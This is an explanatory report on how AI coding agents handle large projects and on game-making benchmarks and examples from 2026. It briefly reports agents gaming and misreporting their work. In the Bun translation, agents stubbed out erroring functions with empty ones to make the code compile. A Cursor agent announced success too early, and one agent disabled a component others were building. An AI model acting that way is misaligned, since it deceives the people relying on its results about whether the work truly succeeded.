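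Model makers now advertise their models' ability to take notes. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" and uses its own notes to improve its work. In the card game Slay the Spire, being able to keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Anthropic doesn't give the scores, so the size of the gain is unknown.

In OpenAI's coding program Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search its earlier windows, so it could find the first day's discussion of cents even if no note mentions it, but it would have to start the search itself. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI's announcement gives no measurements of how much it helps.

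### The repository and its tests as memory

The code itself can also preserve the rule. If the payment function calls its input price_cents and accepts only whole numbers, an agent that opens the function learns the rule, and one that passes 19.99 gets an error. A test can check that an input of 1999 charges the customer $19.99. If an agent's change breaks this, the test fails when it is run, whereas a note gives no warning.

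Tests catch only the errors they cover, though, so a project can still lose track of a fact. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old code stored long file names in blocks with a size of 2,048. The new code used 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. No later phase did, and a test suite with more than a million checks did not catch the error. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects exceeded that limit.

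Code also tends to record decisions without the reasons for them. A later agent might change cents to dollars because dollars are easier to read. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a remedy. Agents record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision references the document. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, checks these references. Cursor also had the opposite problem of agents avoiding changes to core code even when it was wrong. It now lets an agent break other parts of the program on purpose and leave a comment explaining why. Agents whose code stops compiling find the comment and adapt.

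### Sub-agents with separate windows

Sub-agents can both search a program and write parts of it. In the system Lin describes, a planner divides the project and may create further planners for large parts, while workers write the code. Each worker sends its planner a single hand-off note with its results, concerns and anything it did differently from the plan.

The cents rule can now get lost between planner and worker in either direction. The planner may leave it out of the refund task, or the worker who first chose cents may report only that the payment code is done. Two planners may also decide separately, one choosing cents and the other dollars, which Lin calls "split-brain design". Cursor's fix was to have planners make design decisions themselves and check that the same question isn't decided in two parts of the project.

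Separate windows can also help, since a reviewer who doesn't know the author's reasoning is less likely to accept it. Sumner had at least two agents review each change to Bun without seeing the author's reasoning, with instructions to look for ways the change was wrong.

### Recursive language models

A recursive language model treats its input as data that it can query with code. Zhang and colleagues built one in Python, and it works as follows:

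1. The harness stores the whole input in a variable. The model sees only its length, a short beginning and instructions for reading the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the input, print parts of it or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can send any piece to a fresh copy of the model with a question, and store the answer in another variable.
4. The model sees a short extract of whatever its code prints, and decides what to do next.
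5. When the code has put together a final answer, the harness returns it.

An ordinary agent has to write out each request to a sub-agent. An agent that calls sub-agents from code can use a short loop to send them ten million tokens in 200 pieces of 50,000 and ask how each piece represents prices. The code also assembles the answer from parts, so the answer can be longer than the model's output limit.

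This method never deletes the cents rule, but the model may fail to find it. A search for "cents" would miss the rule if it were worded as "amounts must be in the smallest unit of the currency." Asking about every piece is safer, but the model must first suspect that a rule about prices exists.

### Comparisons with putting everything in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on four tests. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about codebases. Each BrowseComp-Plus question requires finding evidence in several of 1,000 documents. Answers in OOLONG, the aggregation test in ATLAS, depend on nearly every entry in the input, and answers in OOLONG-Pairs depend on nearly every pair of entries. The first five rows use GPT-5 as the main model, and the last two use Claude Opus 4.1.

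| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls to other copies | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
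| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Code agent, input in the prompt | 12.0 | 0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code agent, input in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

GPT-5 could take in at most 272,000 tokens, so all of the BrowseComp-Plus inputs and some of the CodeQA inputs were too long for it. Those two columns mainly show that the methods work on inputs that don't fit in a single prompt. The OOLONG columns are more informative about larger windows, because all the text fitted. Even there, the recursive model did better than GPT-5 with all the text in its prompt, and Claude Code did better when it got the same text as a file.

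The comparison has some weaknesses. The OOLONG tests have only 50 and 20 questions, so the 12-point difference on the first may partly be luck. The summaries in the compaction runs came from GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, because GPT-5 would have cost too much. On OOLONG, the recursive model also cost an average of 43 cents, compared with 14 for a plain prompt, and it did consistently better only on inputs above about 16,000 tokens.

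Letting the copies call further copies had mixed results. With three levels, GPT-5 improved to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs but fell to 58.0 on CodeQA. Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 to 26.0 on OOLONG when it went from one level to two, because its code often contained errors and the errors multiplied. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated part of the research with two other models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and a sharp increase in the number of tokens.

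GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models learn unfamiliar environments, suggest that keeping earlier work still matters for newer models. Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness for $26,000. In OpenAI's harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The harnesses differ in both features, so the results don't show how much compaction contributed.

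### A C compiler by 16 agents

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported on one of the first large programs that agents wrote almost without supervision. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he described asking 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could build Linux.

Each agent worked in a loop of short sessions. It started each session with an empty window and read progress files to find out where the project stood. It then claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. Git, which tracked changes, stopped a second agent from claiming the same task. When the agent had finished and merged its work, it removed the claim and the loop started a new session.

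Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines, or about a million tokens, so the agents wrote roughly 140 tokens for every token of the finished program, counting reasoning, commands and code they later replaced. The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as SQLite and FFmpeg, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

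Carlini left the programming to the agents but put a lot of work into the tests and the harness. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of Linux and the new compiler to build only the remaining files. If the result failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built, so each agent could work on different files. Most new projects have no existing equivalent to test against in this way.

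The compiler still had some faults. The agents could not make the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs small enough, so GCC has to compile that part. The programs the compiler produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several limitations but did not fully succeed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

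The model's ability mattered as well as its memory. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. One of them, Opus 4.5, wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large program.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor's browser experiment was about ten times as large. Lin began with a single agent, which lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing success too early. Lin then gave a group of agents equal roles and a shared file for claiming tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held on to the file for too long, so 20 of them got only as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Carlini's similar scheme worked, perhaps because each task had its own file and Git settled the conflicts.

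Agents split into planners and workers did much better. They ran for about a week in January 2026 and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak, and that nobody could steer them during a run. He does not give a total cost.

People disagreed about whether the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works", according to Fortune (2026). In a demonstration for Willison, it displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly but in usable form. It could not run JavaScript, which most modern websites need, because an agent had switched that part off while other agents were still building it. Cursor also let agents submit code with small errors, assuming other agents would soon fix them, so someone who downloaded the code before a fix could get a version that did not compile.

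Critics could also question Cursor's claim that the agents built the browser "from scratch", because the agents included outside libraries for drawing, page layout and JavaScript. One agent added a JavaScript library to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing the browser's own. Lin blames the instructions, which didn't specify which libraries were allowed.

A million lines may also be far more than the job required. Willison describes another project in which one engineer, using one agent, produced "a very solid basic renderer" of 20,000 lines in three days. The two programs don't do all the same things, but the smaller one is only about 200,000 tokens and would fit in a single window. Lin later wrote that Cursor's browser had proved the concept but "fell far short of polished software". That seems fair, since the browser shows some real pages but can't run most websites properly.

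The browser also shows that remembering a decision does not help if the decision was wrong. The agents built their first version only for pages without JavaScript, and its design could not be extended into a full browser. Lin attributes this to the original specification.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

In July 2026, Cursor tested an improved system on a smaller program. The agents had to write a database in Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual, with no internet access and no SQLite code. Lin ran the old and new systems with the same models and scored them on a hidden collection of millions of database queries. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the queries, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. All of the new system's runs eventually reached 100%.

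The old system's main problem was coordination. With the model Grok 4.5, its agents submitted 68,000 changes in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts, and they created three separate packages for SQL, a database query language. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every query, but the old one used 64,305 lines and the new one 9,908.

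Costs ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 writing the code, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 doing both. The queries test only whether the database returns correct results, not whether it would protect data during a power failure, for example. The 9,908-line version is about 99,000 tokens long, roughly a tenth of a million-token window.

### Other large projects of 2026

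The translation of Bun into Rust in May is the best-documented case of agents working on a project far larger than their context window. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the translation has about 780,000. Sumner spent three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and agents then compiled a table of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Up to 64 agents, using an early version of Fable 5, followed these two files for 11 days.

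Sumner watched the agents for most of that time and changed their instructions when they made mistakes. Early on, the agents undid one another's work with Git commands. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. The finished program passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms, but users later found 19 new faults, all since fixed.

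The bill was about $165,000. At Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 5.9 billion new input tokens cost $59,000 and 690 million output tokens cost $34,500. Most of the remaining $72,000 went to reading 72 billion tokens from the cache, because many agents were given the same material repeatedly. These reads were the largest expense, but at Fable 5.1's later cache price they would cost $18,000.

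Bun is a translation, so the design and the tests already existed. The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this objection understates the result, because anyone who can build a way to check the program can have agents refine it until it works. That is a demanding condition for a new program. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, Dan Luu gives another example of careful checking. Michael Malis tested pgrust, an AI-assisted version of the database Postgres, so thoroughly that the tests also found real bugs in Postgres. Luu adds that most AI rewrites are low quality.

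Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started from an empty repository. In five months, agents wrote about a million lines, including tests and documentation, for a product with hundreds of internal users. Three engineers, later seven, chose the work and checked the results but wrote no code. They spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they turned their standards into automatic rules and had agents do the cleaning.

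| Project | Finished size in lines | Size in million-token windows | Agents and time | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | 1 | 16 agents, two weeks | just under $20,000 | Carlini |
| Browser | over 1 million | over 10 | up to 2,000 agents, about a week | not given | Lin |
| OpenAI's internal product | about 1 million | 10 | agents under three to seven engineers, five months | not given | Lopopolo |
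| Bun in Rust | about 780,000 | 8 | up to 64 agents, 11 days | about $165,000 | Sumner |
| SQLite from its manual, cheapest run | 4,645 | 0.05 | more than four hours | $1,339 | Lin |

Other reports are less detailed. d3dev's *Cursor* lists further runs by Cursor, including a 1.6-million-line imitation of Excel. Anthropic says that Fable 5 made a change across the 50-million-line codebase of the payment company Stripe in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. That codebase would fill about 500 context windows. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks with no human-written code, and also mentions sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

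The most recent case is ArtCraft, a set of apps that imitate commercial programs such as Adobe's. A small team started it with agents at the end of September 2026. Six weeks later, the first seven apps averaged half a million lines of code, according to a study covered in Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026). By then about 300 people had contributed to each app on average, so the total is weak evidence of what agents can do by themselves.

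### Whether larger windows are still needed

Lin suspects that groups of agents do well mainly because each window holds only what one job requires, and less because the agents work in parallel. A single agent has to keep track of both the plan and the details, and it ends up neglecting one of them. If Lin is right, a larger window would mostly add distractions. The OOLONG results support this, since the models did better when they read the text in parts, even though all of it would have fit in the window.

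However, dividing the work creates problems that a single window would avoid. Carlini's agents spent a significant part of each session finding out where the project stood, and one of them was assigned to merge duplicate code. Cursor had to build its own version-control system and assign neutral agents to settle conflicts. These measures compensate for each agent's inability to see what the others are doing. The OOLONG comparison also used models from 2025, and the performance of a newer model such as Astra may drop much less when everything is in its window.

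Developers have to split up the work on a program of ten million tokens, because none of the leading models has a window that large. The Bun translation shows that a project doesn't have to fit in the window if the work divides into parts and good tests exist. So the first premise of the argument is not strictly necessary. For smaller programs, a larger window probably still helps by reducing the number of summaries and hand-offs.

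A fair test would give the same model the same project and budget twice, once in a window that holds everything and once in small windows with notes and sub-agents. Lin's SQLite runs compared two multi-agent systems, so they don't provide this test.

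## Complete games

Hidden tests can show whether a game works, but not whether anyone would want to play it. In June 2026, the best agent in a benchmark of small games earned 41% of the available points, with its lowest marks for content and artwork. That autumn, two developers described games that newer Claude models had made and that people enjoyed. A model finished one of them overnight from a single prompt and a child's drawings.

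### What a game needs besides code

Most developers build their games on an engine, such as Godot, Unity or Unreal, which is a program that draws the picture, reads the controls and works out which objects touch. A game built this way consists of scenes, which are arrangements of objects, cameras and lights, plus scripts that control the objects, and pictures, animations and sounds. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding an Italian plumber to a game about running and jumping. The plumber needs separate animations for standing, running and jumping, a script that responds to the controls, and sound effects for his actions. To land on a turtle, he also needs a collider, the invisible shape an engine uses to detect contact.

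These parts have to match. If an artist makes the plumber taller but nobody enlarges the collider, the plumber's head will pass through ceilings. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *UnityBench-Mini3D* that a project can compile and start normally yet still have faults of this kind, such as a character that sinks through the floor or a display that never updates.

The numbers have to be right too. In a simple game, a character that takes off at speed v against gravity g rises to a height of:

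h = v² / 2g

Suppose a ledge is 3 metres up and gravity is 20 metres per second squared. If the plumber takes off at 11 metres per second, he rises 3.03 metres and reaches the ledge. At 10.5 he rises only 2.76 metres, so nobody can finish the level, although the code has no error. The jump also has to feel right. With gravity at 5 and a take-off speed of 5.5, the plumber still rises 3.03 metres but stays in the air for 2.2 seconds instead of 1.1, which feels more like jumping on the moon.

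A copy that gets the physics slightly wrong can lose what people liked about a game. In *AI Can't Recreate Thrust (But It Can Help You Understand It)*, Randall (2026) describes asking Claude for a version of Thrust, a 1986 game about flying a ship through caves against gravity. Randall called the result "slop", then used AI to recover the exact physics from the original's machine code, which explained why the game feels the way it does. Randall did this in February 2026, and several newer models have been released since.

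Someone also has to make the many small design decisions that a short description leaves open. Willison links to game designer Liz England's list of questions about doors, such as whether they can lock and how a player tells a locked door from one that will never open. The hardest decisions concern the loop, the short cycle of actions a player repeats, such as exploring, collecting and upgrading. Adding levels to a game with a dull loop makes it longer but not more interesting.

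### Why someone has to play it

Much of a game never appears as text in the context window. The Godot engine stores its scenes as text, so a model can read that a coin is at position (412, 96), but it needs the pictures to tell whether a tree hides the coin. In *GameDevBench*, 82.4% of the tasks come with pictures, sounds, fonts or similar files. Models can look at pictures, and a larger window has room for more of them, but no file contains what happens when a player presses the jump button at the edge of a cliff.

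*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that show up only in play, including controls that don't respond, enemies that never act and goals players can't reach. An agent can look for these by playing its own game, but the images use a lot of context. At 250 tokens per image, the figure Epoch AI used for screen recordings, ten minutes of play at 60 frames per second would take 9 million tokens. Two frames per second would take 300,000, but the agent could easily miss a flash that lasts a tenth of a second. Agents therefore look at a few screenshots, or write scripts that press buttons and check the score.

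Chi and colleagues measured how much visual feedback helps agents. Their benchmark has 333 small tasks in existing Godot projects, such as adding a walking animation or a minimap, and automatic tests check the results. GPT-5.4 solved 41.1% of the tasks with only basic instructions for running Godot, and 52.0% when it also got visual feedback. The researchers tried screenshots of the editor and video of the running game, and nearly every model improved. Even so, the agents solved an average of 33.0% of the tasks involving two-dimensional graphics, compared with 51.4% of those involving game rules.

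### Whole games in GameCraft-Bench

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents can make an entire game. Their 140 tasks cover 15 genres, including platform games, card games, horror and racing. For each task, an experienced player wrote a description of the game and a hidden list of up to 24 things to look for. The player then built a rough version in the Godot engine to check that the task was possible. The agent gets the description, the engine, its documentation and a shared collection of artwork.

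Two games made from the same description can have different controls and levels, so a fixed test script wouldn't work for both. Each agent therefore has to submit recordings of mouse and keyboard input that demonstrate its game. The scoring works as follows:

1. The testers start the game. If it doesn't run, or if they can't read any of the recordings, the score is zero.
2. They replay each recording in a fresh copy of the game and film the screen.
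3. An AI judge looks at two frames per second and scores each item on the hidden list.
4. For something that needs to appear only once, such as a boss fight, the best score from any recording counts. For something that should hold throughout, such as readable text, the average counts.

The items form four groups, which the researchers combine with fixed weights:

Score = BUILD × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)

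BUILD is 1 if the game passes the first step and 0 if it doesn't. M (mechanics) measures whether the basic rules work, and D (depth) measures the amount and variety of content. V is for how clearly the screen shows what is going on, and A is for art and presentation. The table gives the seven models' results as percentages.

| Model | Overall | Mechanics | Depth | Clarity | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
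| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.46 | 55.34 | 39.48 | 42.78 | 36.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.49 | 54.36 | 38.61 | 41.84 | 32.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.65 | 39.76 | 28.07 | 33.66 | 27.99 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 24.10 | 32.33 | 22.59 | 27.45 | 20.65 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.29 | 25.23 | 17.80 | 21.14 | 14.59 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.95 | 14.27 | 9.92 | 14.92 | 8.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.15 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 1.97 | 2.63 |

The top five models all scored highest on mechanics and lowest on art. These group scores are better evidence of where models struggle than the points lost in each group, which depend on the group's weight. About three quarters of the points Opus 4.7 lost were for depth and art, but those two groups carry 70% of the weight. With equal weights, Opus 4.7 would have scored 43.6, so the weighting doesn't explain its low result.

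Full marks require publishable quality, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that 41% of the game worked. The judge gives at most half marks to a feature that exists only as a label, or that the agent drew mainly with raw shapes or the engine's standard buttons. A card game with perfect rules and plain rectangles for cards could therefore lose a lot of points. Some low scores also have little to do with the games themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often ignored the instructions for submitting recordings, so the judge had nothing to look at.

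More tool calls didn't reliably lead to better games. MiMo-V2.5-Pro typically used 128 per game, and the number of calls had almost no correlation with the score (0.016). Luo and colleagues put more emphasis on looking at the screen. Kimi K2.6 looked about 21 times per game, and in one strategy game it found and fixed misaligned units and missing highlights. However, GPT-5.5 looked only twice per game and nearly matched Opus 4.7, which looked 14 times. Chi and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence that visual feedback helps, because it compared the same model with and without that feedback.

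The judge, GPT-5.5, was consistent. Its scores typically varied by half a percentage point or less when it scored the same evidence ten times. Its accuracy is less certain. On Kimi's games in three genres, people gave an average of 22.7% and the judge gave 26.0%. People were stricter about depth and art, so the agents may be even weaker in their weakest areas than their scores in the table indicate, although the sample was small.

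A bigger problem is that the agent chooses which recordings the judge sees. In *GameLogicBench*, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) object that faults outside the submitted recordings can go unnoticed. For example, a game might crash when the player opens the map, but the judge won't see the crash if no submitted recording shows a player opening it. The benchmark also leaves out sound, three-dimensional games and multiplayer games, and Luo and colleagues say it doesn't measure fun.

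The models in the table are also out of date. Claude Opus 5 solved many more of the E2E-SWE projects than GPT-5.5 did, so current models would probably make better games.

### Rules and scenes in existing games

Two later benchmarks include newer models, but their tasks start from an existing project. Che and colleagues gave agents 72 tasks, each adding one game rule or ability to a Godot project. In one task, the agent rebuilds the code that moves a character so that the character can climb low steps from any direction but not high ones. The agent can try a scene in which the character approaches a step from one side. The hidden tests include a scene in which the character approaches from the other side and there is a wall farther along that is too high to climb.

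The tests check the rules at every tick (one update of the game's simulation). A test that checked only the final state could miss a character that walked through a wall and then stopped in the right place. The 72 jobs have 1,451 test cases in total, and no AI judge is involved.

Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 52.8% of the jobs. It solved 61.9% of the jobs that involved one mechanic in a tiny project, 53.6% of those that combined several mechanics, and 43.5% of those in larger projects. In about three quarters of the failed scenarios across all the models, the game ran but broke a rule.

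The larger projects average 17,599 lines, or about 176,000 tokens at ten tokens per line, and the largest has 62,895 lines, or about 629,000 tokens. All would fit in Opus 5's million-token window, so a small window can't explain why the model failed more than half of these jobs. The drop may not come from project size either, because the larger projects also had harder jobs. Che and colleagues' solutions average 316 lines for the larger projects and 63 for the tiny ones.

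*UnityBench-Mini3D* gives agents 77 tasks in 3D Unity projects, such as building a race track on a landscape or making a firework explode. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models in nine harnesses and scored each task by the share of its tests that passed. The average score was 80.9% on easy tasks, 35.2% on hard ones and 57.7% overall. Opus 5 led with 68.8% in Codely, a harness made for Unity. It passed 87% of the tests on particles and surface effects but only 49% of those on scene construction, where the agent has to arrange objects in space, as it would to build a whole level.

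| Benchmark | The agent's job | Strongest models tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GameDevBench* | 333 small changes to Godot projects | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% of jobs solved by the best agent |
| *GameCraft-Bench* | 140 complete two-dimensional games | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | 41.5% of points for the best agent |
| *GameLogicBench* | 72 rules or abilities in Godot projects | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.8% of jobs solved by the best agent |
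| *UnityBench-Mini3D* | 77 jobs in three-dimensional Unity projects | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% of tests passed, on average per job, by the best model in Codely |

These percentages aren't comparable, because *GameDevBench* and *GameLogicBench* give no credit for partial solutions and the other two do. None of them measures whether a game is enjoyable. Che and colleagues rejected any mechanic whose correctness depended on how it looked or felt, because a program can't check that.

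### Willison's games of August and October

The evidence about fun comes mainly from reports by people who made games and played them. These reports cover very different kinds of game. An arcade game has rules that a player can learn in a minute and rounds that last a few minutes. A game with many levels needs new enemies and places to keep the player interested. A commercial release also has to satisfy strangers who paid for it, run on many kinds of computer and keep working after updates. The largest commercial games take hundreds of people several years to make.

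*One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes an attempt in August 2026 to generate an arcade game from one prompt. Willison gave the agent a short description, a picture that older AI models had made in 2022, and access to an image generator, and told it to make the game fun and ask no questions. The agent tested its work in an automated browser and fixed several faults, including an invisible panel that blocked the button for starting the next night.

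Willison concluded that "it's not a good game". The player was a raccoon collecting loot in a yard while avoiding guards. The game was very easy, and a player who had collected everything could only wait for dawn. The description mentioned a team of raccoons, but the other two were just decoration beside a dumpster. The agent had checked that the nights ended and that the guard dog gave chase, but it couldn't tell from those checks that the game was boring.

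Two days later, Willison gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol and got a much better game, in which the player rescues the other raccoons from a museum and robs it with them. But each raccoon had a huge black ball over its head. The agent had looked at screenshots but missed this, so Willison had to ask for a fix. The session took 52 minutes and would have cost $23.28 at normal prices. The model wrote only 148,000 tokens but read 32.5 million from the cache.

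Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, presents four browser games that he "genuinely enjoyed playing". He made them by vibe coding, which means prompting a model without reading the code. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had changed his mind and convinced him that models could design games.

In the smallest game, Tree Appreciator, the player looks for differences between two nearly identical trees. Willison described the idea in two sentences, asked for something "both fun and beautiful", and named a 3D graphics library. After three hours and seven minutes, with no further prompts, the model returned a game with music and achievements. Emberwick, a fantasy village to explore, began as a demonstration. Willison then asked for hills, tunnels under the houses and a cave with a sleeping troll. The fourth game is Pumpkin Farmer, also called Quarter Sun Cove.

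Battle Drones, a strategy game about two robot armies, has the best-documented development. In *Battle Drones*, Willison (2026) describes the first version, which Claude Fable 5 made in July, as barely a proof of concept. In October he asked Opus 5.5 to improve the graphics and gameplay "massively". The new version had five attractive maps, but he still got bored quickly. He then told the same model to "Make it a LOT more fun", and the resulting version was much more fun.

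These attempts suggest that both the model and the request mattered. Fable 5 made a dull game in August even though the prompt asked for fun, and Opus 5.5 made a dull version of Battle Drones when the prompt asked only for improvements. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the games were different and Willison was the only judge.

Battle Drones also took much more than one prompt. It went through 12 major versions and 321 commits, or saved sets of changes. Willison read almost none of the code, but he supplied much of the direction by playing the game often and choosing what to add, including a giant robot, random maps and multiplayer. The result is well beyond a simple arcade game, with 25 kinds of building, vehicle and soldier.

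### A beat 'em up made overnight

Lex Toumbourou's game started as a birthday request from a nephew, who had already drawn five heroes, a vehicle and twelve villains. The first version, in June 2026, used Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and a ready-made template for side-scrolling games. In it, one hero fought skeletons on a plain green field. Toumbourou thought it wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes.

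*Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes a second attempt at the game, made with early access to Claude Fable 5.2. One evening Toumbourou gave the model the drawings, the June version, and access to an image generator from OpenAI and a sound generator from ElevenLabs. Toumbourou asked it to finish the game, make it as fun as the classic Ninja Turtles arcade games and let up to four people play. The model could also use any artwork it found online and start again where that made sense.

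By morning the model had thrown away most of the old code and made a game with twelve stages. It had generated about 175 images and 140 audio clips, and added cutscenes, crates to smash and an ending that nobody had asked for. The model had also written a bot that played through every stage in a browser, and had checked the screenshots for problems. This testing can catch some faults that *GameCraft-Bench* could miss, because the bot had to get through the whole game rather than a chosen part.

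The children loved the game, and the nephew said it was exactly what he had imagined. Playing it with the family still led to changes. One boy wanted his character to turn into the Hulk, the nephew wanted a stronger special weapon, and the family then added relatives as characters. For each relative, Toumbourou gave the model a few photos and a special move that the nephew had chosen.

"One-shotted" is accurate for the overnight version, but a child had already designed the characters and outlined the story, and the prompt pointed to a well-known style of game. The new model also had more to work with than the models had in June, so the improvement can't all be credited to the model. A larger context window explains little of the improvement, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 already had million-token windows when they made the dull version.

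### Other reports and how people choose them

*Man creates playable 3D adventure game in just 24 hours using AI* (Edwards, 2026) covers Sumiro, a browser adventure in the style of Japanese ink painting, with puzzles and enemies. *How I rebuilt a game from my childhood using Claude* (tgvashworth) describes an earlier project, a game in which players program robots to fight one another. The table compares what went into five of the games.

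| Game | Models | Starting material | Other tools | Human part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree Appreciator | Claude Opus 5.5 | A two-sentence idea | Graphics library | One prompt | Willison |
| Battle Drones | Claude Fable 5, then Opus 5.5 | An idea based on a 1995 strategy game | Image generator, game framework | 12 versions, with frequent playing | Willison |
| The beat 'em up | Claude Fable 5.2 | Drawings and an earlier version | Image and sound generators | One prompt, then changes after playing | Toumbourou |
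| Sumiro | Claude Opus 5.5 | The developer's own idea | Image and 3D-model generators, Blender | A series of prompts over 24 hours | Edwards |
| My Robot Battle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Memories of a childhood game | 77 sub-agents | About 98 prompts | tgvashworth |

Reports like these can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. If a thousand people tried to make a game overnight and only ten succeeded, those ten would be the most likely to write about it. Toumbourou's June version and Willison's raccoon game are useful partly because they are failures that their developers published.

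The developers are also unusual. In November, Willison said he could work so fast with agents because of his engineering skills, and he had trouble imagining someone without technical knowledge making software that is good for other people to use. Toumbourou's players were the family the game was about, so they were a very friendly audience.

### Finishing and selling a game

One person without those skills did finish a game for other people. *i vibe coded a wargame in 30 minutes* (edwardfarren, August 2026) describes giving ChatGPT the rules of a one-player wargame and a picture of its map. A playable version was ready in less than half an hour. Turning it into a stable game for military education took another 20 to 25 hours, more than 300 prompts and at least 60 numbered builds. The rules and map already existed, so most of that time went into making a finished design work properly.

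The clearest commercial success is Slotbound, in which the player pulls a slot machine's lever to summon an army. According to GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam*, it came out on the PC game store Steam on 13 November 2026. It sold over 200,000 copies in six days, and 91% of its reviews were positive. The developer, who goes by Optima Arch, had no traditional background in game development and used generative AI throughout.

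Thousands of strangers paid for the game and most reviewers liked it, which is much stronger evidence of quality than one developer's opinion. But it took a long time to make. PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик без опыта в геймдеве создал на ИИ успешный азартный рогалик Slotbound* says a demo came out on 10 July after eight months of work, which fits the developer's own figure of just over a year by November. Optima Arch calls the game "AI-assisted". Slotbound shows that AI can help a beginner make a commercial hit, but not that a model can produce one from a description.

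The company Spawn relies much more heavily on agents. Its product is an online world that players change by typing requests, and Willison needed only a few minutes to get a castle and a dragon to ride. Jacob Sansbury, who is building it, says that agents develop it autonomously and release changes every hour. The company spends more than $3 million a month on tokens, 30 times its payroll. Because agents keep changing the product, it provides little evidence about whether they could finish a game that a studio sells once. Few small studios could afford to spend this much.

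Some developers already treat AI-made games as competition. Grayson (2026) reports in *Game Developers Fear That Thieving AI Vibecoders Will Make Free Game Demos* that developers fear people will use AI to copy the free demos on Steam. An analyst gives a similar warning in GamesRadar+'s *Good games will get cloned and buried*. Copying a demo is easier than inventing a game because someone has already found a fun gameplay loop and the copier can play it.

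None of these games is close in size to a big studio production. The strongest examples of games generated from a prompt are browser games that one person can play through and judge in an evening. Slotbound is a commercial release, but a person worked on it for a year.

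## Whether a generated project can be extended and trusted

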